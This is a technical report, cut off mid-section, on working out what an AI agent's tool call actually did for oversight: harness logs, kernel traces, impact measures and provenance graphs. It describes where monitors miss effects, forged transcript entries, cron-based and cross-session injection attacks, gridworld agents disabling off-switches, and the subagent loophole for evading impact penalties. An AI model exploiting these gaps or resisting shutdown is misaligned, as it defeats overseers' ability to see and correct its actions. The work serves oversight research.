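# Defining What an AI Agent's Action Actually Did for Oversight

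## From a tool call to its effects

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model chooses actions and ordinary code carries them out. The model only produces text. To run a command or edit a file, for example, it writes a request in a fixed format, and the code acts on it. The effects can go well beyond what is written in the request. One short command can start dozens of programs, contact other machines and leave behind a job that runs the next day. People who oversee agents often have to work out what an action did from only the request and a few lines of output.

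### The agent, the harness and the call

The harness is the software around the model. *SkVM* (2026) describes it as a layer between the model and the operating environment that registers the tools the model can call, dispatches the calls and controls how much of the conversation the model receives. According to *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026), some authors use an older word, "scaffold", for what developers assemble before the model runs (instructions, tool definitions) and reserve "harness" for the part that executes. This report uses "harness" for the whole layer, because harnesses rebuild the scaffold's contents as they run, which makes the distinction hard to maintain.

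The harness of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, sends the model the user's request and a list of tools (Bolin, 2026, *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*). The model returns either a final message or a tool call, which consists of a tool's name and arguments. The harness executes any tool call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again, possibly hundreds of times for one request. In Bolin's example, the model calls the `shell` tool with a command to print a README file, and the harness records the call in one entry and the printed text in another. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey, calls logging at this point invocation-level. The declared call is the tool name and arguments as the harness records them.

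Some declared calls specify their effects far more precisely than others. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, built a harness with an `edit_file` tool whose arguments are a path, the old text and the new text, so a reader can tell roughly what the call will change. The same harness has a `bash` tool, which takes any shell command. When they removed the dedicated file, search and web tools and left `bash`, the largest model they tested made 67 calls per task on a benchmark of real software bugs, down from 98, and solved slightly more of the tasks (69.4% against 65.8%). Weaker models did worse with `bash` alone. A capable model can therefore work with fewer calls through the shell alone, but each line of the log then covers more activity. The harness's own record of the files also becomes less complete, because the dedicated file tools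 were what updated it.

### From the command to the kernel

Suppose the call is a shell command that runs a script. The harness starts a shell, a program that interprets commands. The shell runs as a process, which is a running program with its own memory and an identifying number. On Linux, a process usually starts another in two steps: `fork` copies the process, and `execve` replaces the copy's program with a new one. The shell starts the programs named in the script this way, and those programs start others. A process and all the processes it started, directly or through others, form a process tree.

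These processes can reach the disk or the network only through the kernel, the core of the operating system. They do this by making system calls, which the Linux man-pages' *syscalls(2)* describes as "the fundamental interface between an application and the Linux kernel." One system call opens a file, another writes to it, and another connects a socket, the endpoint through which a process exchanges data over the network. Nearly every effect a script has outside its own memory goes through system calls.

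In *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026) compare the process to compilation. A compiler turns source code into machine instructions in stages. Similarly, an agent turns a user's intent into a plan and the plan into tool calls, which the harness and operating system turn into system calls. The comparison is most useful for showing what agents lack. CompCert, a realistic C compiler, comes with a proof that the compiled program behaves as the source prescribes, but no such proof connects "run the tests" with what a test script does. Even when the agent picks the right tool for the right reason, the tool can read unrelated files, contact network addresses that its description never mentions or run further commands. Qu and colleagues worry mainly about malicious third-party tools, but an old, well-meant script can do all of this too.

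The text of a command does not establish what the command did. *EPISTEME* (2026), which presents a harness that checks coding agents' declarations, gives two examples. The command `rm`, which deletes files, changes nothing if the file is missing, and a Python script can write files even when nothing in the command suggests it.

A scheduler runs continuously in the background and starts commands at set times. The usual one on Linux, cron, loads files of jobs and checks every minute which jobs are due, as the Linux man-pages' *cron(8)* describes. The system starts cron, so a job's process descends from cron no matter who wrote the job file.

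The other is encryption. A program normally encrypts its network traffic in a library inside its own process before passing the data to the kernel, so the system call that sends the data carries only ciphertext. *CUSTOS* (2026), on collecting evidence from encrypted networks, lists timing, endpoints and volume as what a passive collector can still see. A program can instead opt in to giving its keys to the kernel, which then does the encrypting, as the Linux kernel documentation's *Kernel TLS* page describes.

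### One call and six events

The following case is invented. A developer tells a coding agent to make a project's tests pass. The agent submits one call, to the shell tool, with the command `run_tests.sh`. A minute later the call returns and the output reports that the tests passed. Six events follow from the start of the script onward:

- E1: a test process writes a report into the project folder.
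- E2: a package installer, which the script runs to fetch a missing library, contacts an outside server over an encrypted connection.
- E3: a background process that the script started keeps running after the call has returned.
- E4: the script adds a scheduled job.
- E5: an hour later the system scheduler runs the job, which deletes old logs.
- E6: the next day a second agent, working on the same machine, reads the report and edits code.

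None of these events requires malice, and some are routine. The shell tool description reproduced in *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) instructs the model to run long-lived commands, such as starting a server, in the background. A server that nobody stops is an example of E3. The later events also have hostile versions. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a staged attack in which an agent wrote a script and an hourly cron entry, and cron later launched a shell that opened a network connection for the attacker. In a second case, which is E6 with a more harmful payload, one agent session wrote an instruction into a file, and a separate session later read the file and ran the command in it.

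### What four records would hold

A monitor is any program, model or person that judges an agent's behavior from some record of it, and a record is whatever the monitor receives. Four records of the example are the tool log from the first agent's harness, a comparison of the project folder just before and just after the call, a kernel trace of every process on the machine for two days, and the package server's access log.

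| Event | Tool log | File comparison | Kernel trace | Remote server |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E1: report | A mention, if the script printed one | The new file and its contents | The process, the path and the write | Nothing |
| E2: installer | A mention, if the installer printed one | Package files, if they landed in the project folder | The process, the server's address and the amount of data | The time, the client's address and the package requested |
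| E3: background process | Usually nothing | Nothing, unless it changed a project file during the call | The start of the process, and no exit | Nothing |
| E4: scheduled job | A mention, if the script printed one | Nothing, since cron's files lie elsewhere | The write to cron's job file | Nothing |
| E5: deletion | Nothing | Nothing, since the comparison ended an hour earlier | Cron starting the job, and the deletions | Nothing |
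| E6: second agent | Nothing | Nothing | The second agent's processes reading the report and writing code | Nothing |

The tool log is best at recording the call itself, which the table leaves out. For anything below the call, it has only what programs printed. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example of the same contrast, in which one monitor records a successful "execute script" call and another records a bash process writing to a file, but neither records both. Even the entry for the call may lack detail. *Auditable Agents* (2026) describes a log that records a database call without the query or the data it returned, so an auditor can tell that the call took place but cannot reconstruct it.

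A tool log can be good evidence only if the agent could not have edited it. In an operating system, the kernel writes the audit trail. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) points out that an agent's transcript instead comes from the process being audited and sits in files that the agent's own tools can modify. In the study's tests, three command-line agents resumed a session from a transcript containing a forged entry, and all three loaded the entry as a message from the user.

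The results of a file comparison depend on which files it covers and when someone makes it. The comparison in the table is more complete than some tools provide. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent, says that the automatic snapshots that let a user undo the agent's edits cover only edits made with the agent's own file tools, not changes made by shell commands. For `run_tests.sh`, those snapshots would not show even E1, which happened inside the project folder during the call.

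The kernel trace records something about all six events, but it covers every program on the machine and doesn't mark E5 or E6 as related to the agent's call. Tracers often keep only the agent's process tree, which removes both events, because cron started one and a different agent started the other. E3 involves a background process that can outlive its parent. When a parent process ends, Linux gives its surviving child a new parent, either the system's first process or a nearer ancestor that has taken on the role, as the Linux man-pages' *PR_SET_CHILD_SUBREAPER(2const)* explain. Someone who lists the running processes the next morning will therefore find the background process under a parent that didn't start it. Only a trace that was already running when the process began will show the original parent. Several research tools try to link kernel events to the model's requests.

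The remote server holds one row, which includes the decrypted content of the request that the other records lack. Somebody else owns the server and may keep the log for a week or not at all.

### What an overseer has to settle

A realized effect is a change or transmission that occurred because the harness executed the call, whether or not anyone recorded it. An action's causal footprint is the set of realized effects that someone attributes to it. Applying these definitions to the six events raises three questions.

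It is unclear which events belong to the action. E2 happened inside the agent's process tree, though the developer never asked for a new library. E5 happened outside the tree but would not have happened without the script.

We need to decide where an action's effects end. E6 depends on another agent's decision, and the resulting edit will have consequences of its own. If we include E6, we need a reason to exclude those later consequences. But if we stop when the call returns, we leave out a deletion that the script itself set up.

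With the tool log alone, an overseer can say that the agent submitted `run_tests.sh` and that certain text came back. The log does not support the much stronger claim that the call deleted nothing. That claim was true when the call returned, but it became false an hour later if E5 counts as an effect of the call.

People need answers for practical reasons. Someone who approves a call in advance wants to know what it may do. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) proposes that platforms sort calls by whether they are reversible, compensable or irreversible, and require extra authorization for irreversible calls, but platforms can't do this until somebody decides which effects count. Assigning blame for the deleted logs requires connecting E5 to the call, and it also requires facts that no trace of events contains. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) notes that a tool history may show that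 an agent sent a message without showing which request authorized the recipient or who can retract the message. Repair also requires knowing the call's effects, because deleting the report leaves the scheduled job in place. Developers who penalize side effects during training must compute the penalty from a definite set of events, so the agent isn't penalized for anything the set omits.

Five bodies of work offer ways to draw the footprint:

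- Impact measures compare what happened with a baseline, such as the agent doing nothing, and count the difference.
- System provenance counts every later event that could have depended on the action through processes, files and connections.
- Reference monitors count the effects that pass a checkpoint the system forces them through.
- Checks against declarations set the observed effects beside what the agent declared or the user authorized, as the harness in *EPISTEME* does after each call.
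- Theories of actual causation count the events that the action in fact caused, under a formal definition of "cause."

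## The footprint as a difference from inaction

Research on impact measures began with agents that learn by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. An agent rewarded only for crossing a room quickly isn't penalized for breaking a vase in its way. Designers can't list everything an agent should leave unchanged, so researchers wanted a general penalty for changing things, which required defining what an agent changes. They defined an action's effect as the difference between what happens after it and what would have happened without it.

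This definition works well on the events that follow `run_tests.sh`. Without the script the old logs would have survived, so their deletion (E5) is part of the call's footprint. The report, the download, the background process and the job entry are included for the same reason. E6 is included if the second agent would have edited the code differently without the report. An operating-system update that installs itself in the same minute is excluded because it would have happened anyway, although a comparison of files before and after the call would include it. The definition also covers events that the call prevents. If the new packages fill the disk and the nightly backup fails, no trace contains a finished backup, but a comparison with what would have happened without the call shows that one is missing.

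### Penalty, baseline and deviation

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, separated such a penalty into two choices. The baseline is the state with which a designer compares the actual one, and the deviation measure is a number for how far apart the two are. At every step the agent receives

r − β · d(s; b)

where r is the reward for its task, s is the actual state, b is the baseline state, d is the deviation measure and β is a positive weight. The deviation measure counts intended and unintended effects alike, and the weight has to separate them. Breaking a vase saves the agent only a few steps, so a modest penalty deters it, whereas an omelette earns enough reward to pay for the broken eggs.

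An overseer who wants to know what a call did needs only the comparison that the penalty is based on. The experiments with penalties are still informative, because an agent that maximizes reward tends to end up in the situations where a comparison gives a strange answer.

### Three baselines and a conveyor belt

The simplest baseline is the starting state, the world as it was when the agent began. Suppose a vase on a conveyor belt is about to fall off the end and break. The owner is scrapping it, and the agent has an unrelated task. The vase is intact in the starting state, so once it breaks, the agent is penalized for the difference. The agent can avoid the penalty by lifting the vase off the belt, which Krakovna and colleagues call interference. In their version, the belt carries sushi to a hungry customer, and the agent takes the dish away.

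The inaction baseline is the state the world would have reached by now if the agent had done nothing since the start. The vase breaks in that world too, so the agent has no reason to meddle. But suppose the agent's task is to rescue the vase, and it gets a reward for lifting it off the belt. The vase is then intact in the actual world and broken in the baseline, so the agent is penalized for the rescue at every later step. It does best to lift the vase off, collect the reward and put the vase back on the belt, which is called offsetting.

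The inaction baseline describes what an agent did more accurately than the starting-state baseline. The starting-state baseline attributes the broken vase to an agent that never touched it, which is wrong with or without a penalty. The inaction baseline correctly attributes the intact vase to the agent. Offsetting arises because the penalty then penalizes this effect, so someone who only wants to describe the effects can ignore the problem.

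*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) removed the incentive to offset by using the stepwise inaction baseline, which is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing instead of its last action. The agent is penalized once for lifting the vase, and not again for leaving it alone afterward.

For tool calls, the stepwise baseline gives the footprint of one call and the inaction baseline gives the footprint of a whole session. The footprints of the individual calls need not add up to the footprint of the session. If one call creates a temporary file and the next deletes it, each call has an effect, but the session leaves no file behind.

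*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) describes an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. Wind will knock over a vase indoors unless the agent closes the door behind it. A stepwise penalty that looks ahead penalizes the agent for the vase as soon as it opens the door. The penalty is the same whether or not the agent then closes the door, even though we want it to undo this effect. The paper concludes that existing baselines either rule out all offsetting or allow harmful offsetting along with the useful kind. It suggests using a causal graph to protect the effects of completing the task while leaving the agent free to undo its other effects. This approach requires a causal graph and a task with a definite goal state.

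### Putting a number on the difference

An early deviation measure is based on how hard it is to get back to the baseline. Let R(x; y) be the reachability of state y from state x, defined as the highest expected value of γᴺ that any way of acting can achieve, where N is the number of steps from x to y and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. It equals 1 if the agent is already in y and 0 if it can never get there. With γ = 1, it is the best achievable probability of ever arriving. The measure is the unreachability of the baseline, 1 − R(s; b). It can't distinguish breaking one vase from breaking a hundred, because either makes the baseline unreachable and scores 1.

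Relative reachability looks at every state the world could be in:

d(s; b) = (1/|S|) · Σₓ max(R(b; x) − R(s; x), 0)

Here |S| is the number of possible states and x is any one of them. The formula averages how much harder each x is to reach from the actual state than from the baseline, counting any x that has become easier to reach as zero.

Krakovna and colleagues work through a case with two breakable vases, and the arithmetic is the same for two log files with no backup. There are four states: both logs exist, only the first is gone, only the second is gone, or both are gone. Suppose a call deletes the first log, and the baseline is that both still exist. An agent can reach all four states from the baseline but only two from the actual state, the present one and the one with both logs gone. With γ = 1, two of the four states have been lost, so the deviation is 2/4 = 0.5. Deleting both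 logs loses three states and raises the deviation to 0.75, while unreachability is 1 in either case. With γ = 0.9, the deviation for deleting the first log is (1 + 0.9)/4 = 0.475, because the state in which only the second log is gone was one step from the baseline and so counts as 0.9.

Attainable utility preservation, the method of Turner and colleagues, replaces states with goals. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions, which need have nothing to do with the task. Qᵢ(s, a) is the total discounted reward the agent could collect under auxiliary function i if it took action a in state s and then pursued that reward as well as possible. The symbol ∅ stands for the no-op, the action of doing nothing. Then

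PENALTY(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

SCALE(s) = Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

and the agent maximizes R(s, a) − λ · PENALTY(s, a)/SCALE(s), where R is the task reward and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Take the two logs again, with one auxiliary function per log that pays 1 for every step that begins with the log in place. With γ = 0.9, doing nothing is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 under each. Deleting the first log is worth 1 under its own function and 10 under the other. The penalty is 9, the scale is 20 and the ratio is 0.45.

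The vertical bars mean that gains count as well as losses. Turner and colleagues wanted this because an agent that expects to be shut down soon gains ability by avoiding shutdown, and a measure of losses alone would miss that. For an overseer of coding agents, such a measure would also miss the ability an agent gains by acquiring a new password.

Both formulas turn the difference between two states into a number rather than a list of events, and the number can be zero even when something clearly happened. If an agent can restore a deleted log from a backup, undiscounted relative reachability scores the deletion at 0. The footprint is better understood as the difference itself, meaning the files, processes and messages that exist in only one branch. A deviation measure can then help rank these items.

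Ranking the effects also requires values that the comparison with inaction does not contain. Lindner and colleagues imagine a chemical plant whose controller is penalized for each kilogram of waste it releases, compared with standing idle. The controller will release a little toxic waste rather than a lot of harmless waste. They point out that the strength of the penalty, λ, is also hard to choose. If λ is too high, the agent does nothing, and a designer who lowers it in steps may go directly from an idle agent to an unsafe one.

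### What happened in the gridworlds

Both teams tested their measures in gridworlds, small grids in which an agent moves one square at a time. Turner and colleagues used five, each with one side effect to avoid: pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling an off-switch, returning a rescued vase to its belt, and stopping a pallet on its way to a person. They drew the auxiliary reward functions at random. Most of their agents planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the world. When they removed design choices one at a time, the agents failed in different ways.

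| Agent | Baseline | What it penalizes | Side effects that occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | Stepwise inaction | Gains and losses | None |
| Losses only | Stepwise inaction | Losses | Disabled the off-switch |
| No forward simulation | Stepwise inaction | Gains and losses | Disabled the off-switch |
| Inaction variant | Inaction | Gains and losses | Returned the vase to the belt |
| Starting-state variant | Starting state | Gains and losses | Disabled the off-switch, stopped the pallet |
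| Relative reachability | Inaction | Losses | Disabled the off-switch, returned the vase to the belt |
| No penalty | None | Nothing | Crate, person and off-switch |

Krakovna and colleagues tested every combination of the three baselines and the deviation measures, averaging over 20 runs and tuning β separately for each penalty. With the starting-state baseline, the agent removed the sushi from the belt under relative reachability and attainable utility. It left the sushi there under unreachability, but only because that penalty was at its maximum whatever the agent did. With the inaction baseline, the agent put the vase back under every penalty on absolute differences, and under the discounted forms of unreachability and relative reachability. The undiscounted forms that ignore gains passed, since lifting a vase is reversible and so not penalized. With the stepwise baseline, every measure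 passed both belt tests. Unreachability failed a test with a box under all three baselines, because the penalty was the same for a box in a corner as for a box one square to the side.

The teams' results conflict in one case, the off-switch world. With every starting-state penalty that Krakovna and colleagues tested, the agent left the switch alone, whereas the starting-state agent of Turner and colleagues disabled it. Such results evidently depend on implementation details as well as the baseline.

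Interference and offsetting appeared in the experiments where the arguments about baselines predict them, which is good evidence for those arguments. The experiments are only weak evidence that anyone can compute these quantities for a real machine, because the worlds had a few dozen squares, a perfect simulator supplied the baselines, and relative reachability required comparing every state with every other.

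### Effects that arrive later

Comparing the two branches just after an action misses the action's delayed effects. Suppose we compare the machine one second after `run_tests.sh` returns with a machine on which nobody ran it. Only the first has the job entry, but both still have the old logs. An hour later the job deletes them. By then the stepwise baseline for the agent's latest call also contains the job, so the logs are deleted in both branches and the deletion is not part of any call's footprint. The comparison also misses what later happens to a vase that an agent places *on* a moving belt.

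In an example from Turner and colleagues, an agent shuts down unless it disables its off-switch within two steps, and its single auxiliary reward is 1 for every step it stays on. Disabling the switch at step 1 has a Q-value of 1/(1 − γ), which is 250 when γ = 0.996. Doing nothing at step 1 has a Q-value of 249, because that value is calculated as if the agent will disable the switch at step 2. The penalty for disabling the switch at step 1 is therefore 1, whereas comparing with actual shutdown would give 250.

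The remedy is an inaction rollout, in which the designer simulates both branches forward with the agent idle in each and compares the resulting states. In one branch the agent has disabled the switch and stays on, and in the other it shuts down. For `run_tests.sh`, after a two-hour rollout, the logs are gone in one branch and present in the other.

A footprint measure must also specify how far ahead to compare the branches. Turner and colleagues compare them at a single later step and ignore anything after it. Krakovna and colleagues sum the differences over all later steps, but they multiply a difference k steps ahead by γᵏ, so distant effects count less. How quickly the weight falls over time depends on the length of a step. With γ = 0.996 and steps of one second, a permanent difference that begins an hour after the call has a total weight of about 0.0000005. With steps of one minute, its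 weight is about 0.79. The same deletion can therefore count as negligible or serious depending on the step length, which has nothing to do with the logs.

A fixed horizon of two hours would include E5 but omit E6, which happens the next day. It would also omit a job scheduled for three hours later, so an agent under a penalty would have a reason to schedule it then. Removing the horizon would include too much. In *Low-impact agency*, a review of the field, Naiff and Goel (2023) observe that lifting a finger can alter the weather, or delay a conception by seconds and so change who is born. They conclude that a usable measure should count only impact that someone could have predicted. That is reasonable for a penalty, but an overseer needs to know about a deletion even if nobody could have predicted it.

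The footprint also depends on what the agent is assumed to do during the rollout. The usual assumption is that it idles, but Lindner and colleagues object that this leaves out the follow-up steps an action may depend on. For example, a coding agent often starts a server in one call and stops it in the next. If the agent idles in the simulation, the server keeps running, and everything it does from then on counts as an effect of the first call. Simulating the agent's real later behavior fixes this, but the first call's footprint then includes later calls.

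### The subagent objection

An agent incurs no penalty for idling under the stepwise baseline. Armstrong (2020) pointed out in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* that an agent can therefore build a second agent, switch it on and idle while the second one works.

Armstrong's gridworld has a blue button that earns the task reward and a red button that defines the penalty. The penalty depends on how quickly the agent could get the red button pressed, and the agent starts eight moves away from it. The agent assembles a robot from parts lying nearby and programs it to stand still for two turns and then do anything. During assembly, the agent could still walk to the red button as fast as before, so the penalty is zero. The agent then idles, and the penalty stays at zero whatever the robot does.

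Rollouts help only in part. If the simulated agent follows some policy other than idling, the robot can preserve the first agent's access to the red button while that agent follows the policy, and otherwise do as it likes. The robot then behaves well in the simulation but not in reality. If the simulated agent idles too, the robot cannot tell the simulation from reality, so it has to keep to the restriction in reality. Armstrong treats this case as equivalent to an inaction baseline from the robot's creation onward. Even then, a penalty on losing abilities restricts the robot, but a penalty on gaining them does not if the agent doesn't control the robot. On this account, the gap weakens attainable utility preservation, which aims to limit an agent's power, more than it weakens relative reachability.

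One commenter on the post traced the loophole to a formula that cannot distinguish subagents from humans, and expected that robust measures would have to encode details of their environment. The commenter compared the problem to deciding who is responsible when a couple's son breaks a vase, which depends partly on his age. Alexander Turner, the first author of *Conservative Agency*, answered that simple measures had already scaled to complex environments and that responsibility is a "red herring" in measuring impact. Another commenter doubted that idle rollouts are an inaction baseline, because the branching point moves forward at every step. Armstrong replied that this makes no difference once the agent idles permanently.

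Naiff and Goel accept the objection and explain that it applies to attainable utility and relative reachability because both concern what *the agent* can do. An alternative from Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein tracks a very large number of facts about the world, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, and a subagent's actions change those facts as much as anyone's. Naiff and Goel add that an agent could persuade a human to do the work instead of using a robot.

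The objection is less damaging for footprints than for penalties, but it leaves two problems. A background process or a scheduled job is a crude subagent, and a comparison of files, processes and messages registers what it does. First, all of its effects have to be attributed to the call that created it, because in every later comparison the job is running whether or not the agent acts. The horizon for that call must therefore last as long as the job does. Second, a process that can detect that it is running in a copy of the machine may behave well there and badly on the original, which is the practical counterpart of the conditional rule. Turner's reply suits a training penalty better than it suits oversight, where someone may have to decide which of two agents is responsible for the damage.

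### Language-model agents

Little work applies impact measures to language-model agents. The closest is *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026), which keeps the form of the attainable utility penalty but replaces its Q-values with overseers' scores. The penalty is Σᵢ |qᵢ(s, a) − qᵢ(s, a₀)|, where qᵢ(s, a) is overseer i's score for action a in state s, and a₀ is a conservative baseline action. The penalty's weight, λ, rises after each observed violation and falls otherwise, so nobody has to choose it in advance.

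The method was tested on 300 real software issues. For each issue, a Claude Sonnet 4.6 agent wrote three patches with different amounts of effort, and half the time it was told to insert a vulnerability in the most thorough one. A weaker model scored each patch over ten calls. The baseline was the least thorough patch, in which the agent was never told to insert a vulnerability. Always choosing the most thorough patch deployed a vulnerability in 55.0% of cases and solved 29.0% of the issues, while always choosing the baseline deployed none and solved 12.0%. With a target of 5%, the method deployed vulnerabilities in 5.0% of cases and solved 14.3% of the issues.

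This is a useful way to choose between actions, but it compares opinions about actions rather than two states of a machine. An effect that no overseer foresees leaves the scores unchanged. Overman and Bayati also have to assume that the baseline action is harmless.

Other recent work borrows less. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) cites relative reachability as a precedent and uses written declarations about tools to sort their calls into classes of reversibility. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) found unauthorized side effects in 15.2% of 2,211 runs by 11 models on email, calendar and ticket tasks. Its test was whether the user had authorized the action, so an authorized deletion would not count, however large its effects. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) extends the theory of the attainable utility penalty to agents that see only part of their situation. None of these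 studies runs an agent's machine forward without the call and lists what differs.

### Running the machine without the call

Doing so for `run_tests.sh` would require a choice of no-op, a copy of the machine and a way to set aside random differences.

The right choice of no-op is not obvious. Lindner and colleagues note that a car whose driver does nothing on a highway will probably crash, so the baseline can itself be a disaster. Krakovna and colleagues point out that, compared with a crash, spilling coffee in the car counts as no impact. An agent halfway through a database migration is in much the same position. For an ordinary tool call, "nothing" could mean that the harness skips the command, that the session ends, or that the developer runs the script by hand. In the last case the logs disappear in the baseline too, so the agent's footprint omits their loss, which was its most serious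 entry. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes a related proposal for judging performance, in which the reference is an agent that always delegates to the human. For measuring what one call did, skipping the command and leaving everything else alone seems the best choice, because it changes the least. Any report of a footprint should state which no-op was used.

The copy has to include more than files. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) tested copies of a simulated environment in which tools sometimes fail at random. They saved 24 states, checked that the copies were identical by their hashes (short fingerprints of the data), and let a fixed program continue from each. At a 5% failure rate, 9 of the 24 copies diverged from the original run, and at a 20% rate, 20 did, because the snapshots had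 left out the current position in the stream of random numbers. Restoring that position made all 24 match the original run. Comparing the copies only with one another would not have revealed the problem, since they always agreed. Checking only outcomes would have missed it too, since the final grades never differed.

That environment was small and self-contained, but a developer's machine interacts with systems and people outside it, and a copy needs them too. If the copy keeps its network connection, its mail programs and scheduled jobs may send real messages a second time. Without the connection, anything that fails for lack of it looks like an effect of the call. Deciding E6 requires running the copy until the next day, with a second agent on it and a developer who behaves as the real one would have. *Testing Agentic Service Systems* (2026) proposes experiments that branch from a frozen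 digital state, and warns that a branch does not by itself establish causation. For physical settings, the experiments start from a digital representation of the observed state.

Even a good copy will differ from the original in timestamps, process numbers and the order in which programs finish. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) address a similar problem. They study failed runs in a simulated retailer's back office and ask whether replacing one action would have saved the run. They restore the state before that action, substitute the new one, let the agent continue five times and record how often it succeeds. Then they repeat the process with the original action as a placebo and subtract its success rate, which removes successes that would have come from just trying again.

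The same design would suit footprints. Someone could run five copies with the call and five without it, and count only the differences between the two groups as effects. A cache file that appears in three copies of each group is probably noise. This is close to a suggestion that Lindner and colleagues take from Armstrong and Levinstein, to compare the probabilities of later states under each course of action instead of two single histories. Lindner and colleagues knew of no implementation in 2021. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026), which uses such comparisons to train coding agents, cautions that averaging cannot generally remove a systematic shift, and a missing network connection is such a shift. Probabilities also describe what a call tends to do. If the logs disappear in four of five copies with the call and in one of five without it, the call made their deletion more likely, but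 it may not have caused the deletion that took place.

All of this depends on a snapshot taken before the call. Without one, anyone investigating later has only the records to work from.

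## The footprint as everything that depends on the action

People who investigate computer break-ins rarely have a snapshot from before the attack, so they use logs to work out which later events the intruder's actions could have influenced. Similarly, a second way to define an agent's footprint is as every event that information or control from the call could have reached. Information reaches a process that reads a file the call wrote, and control reaches a process that the call starts.

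This definition can include events that would have happened the same way without the action. Suppose that during the tests, an operating-system update reads a settings file that `run_tests.sh` has rewritten, then installs itself. If the update would have gone the same way regardless, a comparison with inaction leaves it out. Security researchers call this kind of history provenance, and it includes the update because the script could have affected it.

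### From single break-ins to whole machines

The survey *SoK* (Inam, Chen and colleagues, 2023) credits BackTracker, a 2003 system, with the first use of provenance to investigate intrusions. BackTracker ran the monitored computer as a virtual machine and logged its activity from outside. When an investigator named a suspicious file or process, the system traced backward to whatever could have produced it. *Enriching intrusion alerts through multi-host causality* (King, Mao and colleagues, 2005) added forward tracing, from an alert to its results, and traced in both directions across several machines.

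Other researchers wanted the history of all data, whether or not anyone had broken in. *Provenance-Aware Storage Systems* (Muniswamy-Reddy, Holland and colleagues, 2006) describes PASS, a storage system that automatically keeps the full ancestry of each item. Pasquier and Moyer (2017) presented CamFlow in *Practical Whole-System Provenance Capture*. It records the history of data across a whole machine from inside the Linux kernel, largely at the points where the kernel makes its security checks. Pasquier and Moyer blamed the poor adoption of earlier systems on slow performance, outdated kernels, too much data and designs limited to one machine.

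CamFlow is no longer maintained. Of the eight provenance systems that *A Study of Kernel Telemetry Options for Security-Oriented Provenance* (Houssel, Levillain and colleagues, 2026) compared, only SPADE, from 2012, still has maintainers. Newer tools mostly capture events with eBPF, a Linux facility for running small, safety-checked programs inside the kernel. The well-maintained ones, such as Tracee and Tetragon, are general monitoring tools that could supply the events for a provenance graph but do not build one.

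### Searching forward

Each entry in such a log has a subject (the process that acted), an operation, an object (such as a file, a connection or another process) and a time. In a provenance graph, the entry becomes an edge, an arrow that points in the direction that information or control moved. A write points from the process to the file, a read from the file to the process, and a start from the parent process to the child.

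A forward search begins with a list that contains only the starting process, then goes through the later log entries in time order. If an entry's edge starts at something on the list, the search adds the entry to the footprint and the edge's target to the list. An entry therefore belongs to the footprint if a chain of edges with times t₁ < t₂ < … < tₖ leads to it from the starting process.

Here is a short log for the running example. The search starts from the script at time 0.

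| Time | Subject | Operation | Object | Direction | In the footprint? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Backup program | Reads | Job file | Job file → backup program | No |
| 2 | Script | Writes | Report | Script → report | Yes (E1) |
| 3 | Script | Writes | Job file | Script → job file | Yes (E4) |
| 4 | Cron | Reads | Job file | Job file → cron | Yes |
| 5 | Cron | Starts | Clean-up job | Cron → clean-up job | Yes |
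| 6 | Clean-up job | Deletes | Old logs | Clean-up job → old logs | Yes (E5) |
| 7 | Second agent | Reads | Report | Report → second agent | Yes |
| 8 | Second agent | Writes | Code | Second agent → code | Yes (E6) |

Time order rules out the first entry because the backup program read the job file at time 1, before the script changed it at time 3. Without the times, the graph would contain a path from the script through the job file to the backup program. The table omits the installer and the background process (E2 and E3), which the search reaches in one step because the script started them.

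The search finds E5 without any special rule for schedulers, whereas a trace of the agent's process tree misses it. But cron stays on the list. If cron starts the nightly backup at time 9, the search adds the backup program, every file it writes and every process that later reads those files, even though the test script had nothing to do with the backup.

### Dependency explosion

A kernel log shows what enters and leaves a process, but not what the process does in between. The usual response is to assume that every input influences every later output, but *ProTracer* (2016) points out that this creates many false links. Researchers call the result dependency explosion.

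Suppose a server handles 50 requests in turn, reading each one and then sending a reply. The first reply can depend only on the first request, the second on the first two, and the fiftieth on all 50. Time order therefore allows 1 + 2 + … + 50 = 1,275 possible dependencies of a reply on a request, of which perhaps 50 are real. For n requests the number is n(n + 1)/2, so ten times as many requests produce about a hundred times as many possible dependencies.

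*HADES* (2024) notes that false links also spread between machines if every network connection counts as a link. After the installer in E2 contacts a package server, every computer that then downloads anything from that server appears to depend on the test script.

Most nodes in a provenance graph have few edges. In OpTC, a public data set of computer activity, *ProHunter* (2026) found that over 99% have fewer than ten. But a few busy nodes, such as cron or a web browser, are enough to connect everything else.

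*High Accuracy Attack Provenance via Binary-based Execution Partition* (Lee, Zhang and Xu, 2013) measured how far a forward search spread in a staged break-in. The attacker entered through a file server, installed a backdoor and edited `.bash_history`, where the bash shell keeps past commands. Every time the user logged in afterward, the new shell read that file, so the forward search added the shell and everything the user did with it. The search reached 348 processes and 512 files through 2,135 edges. A backward search from the backdoor was short and accurate because no long-running process lay on that path, but an overseer has to search forward to find an action's footprint.

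### Splitting processes into units

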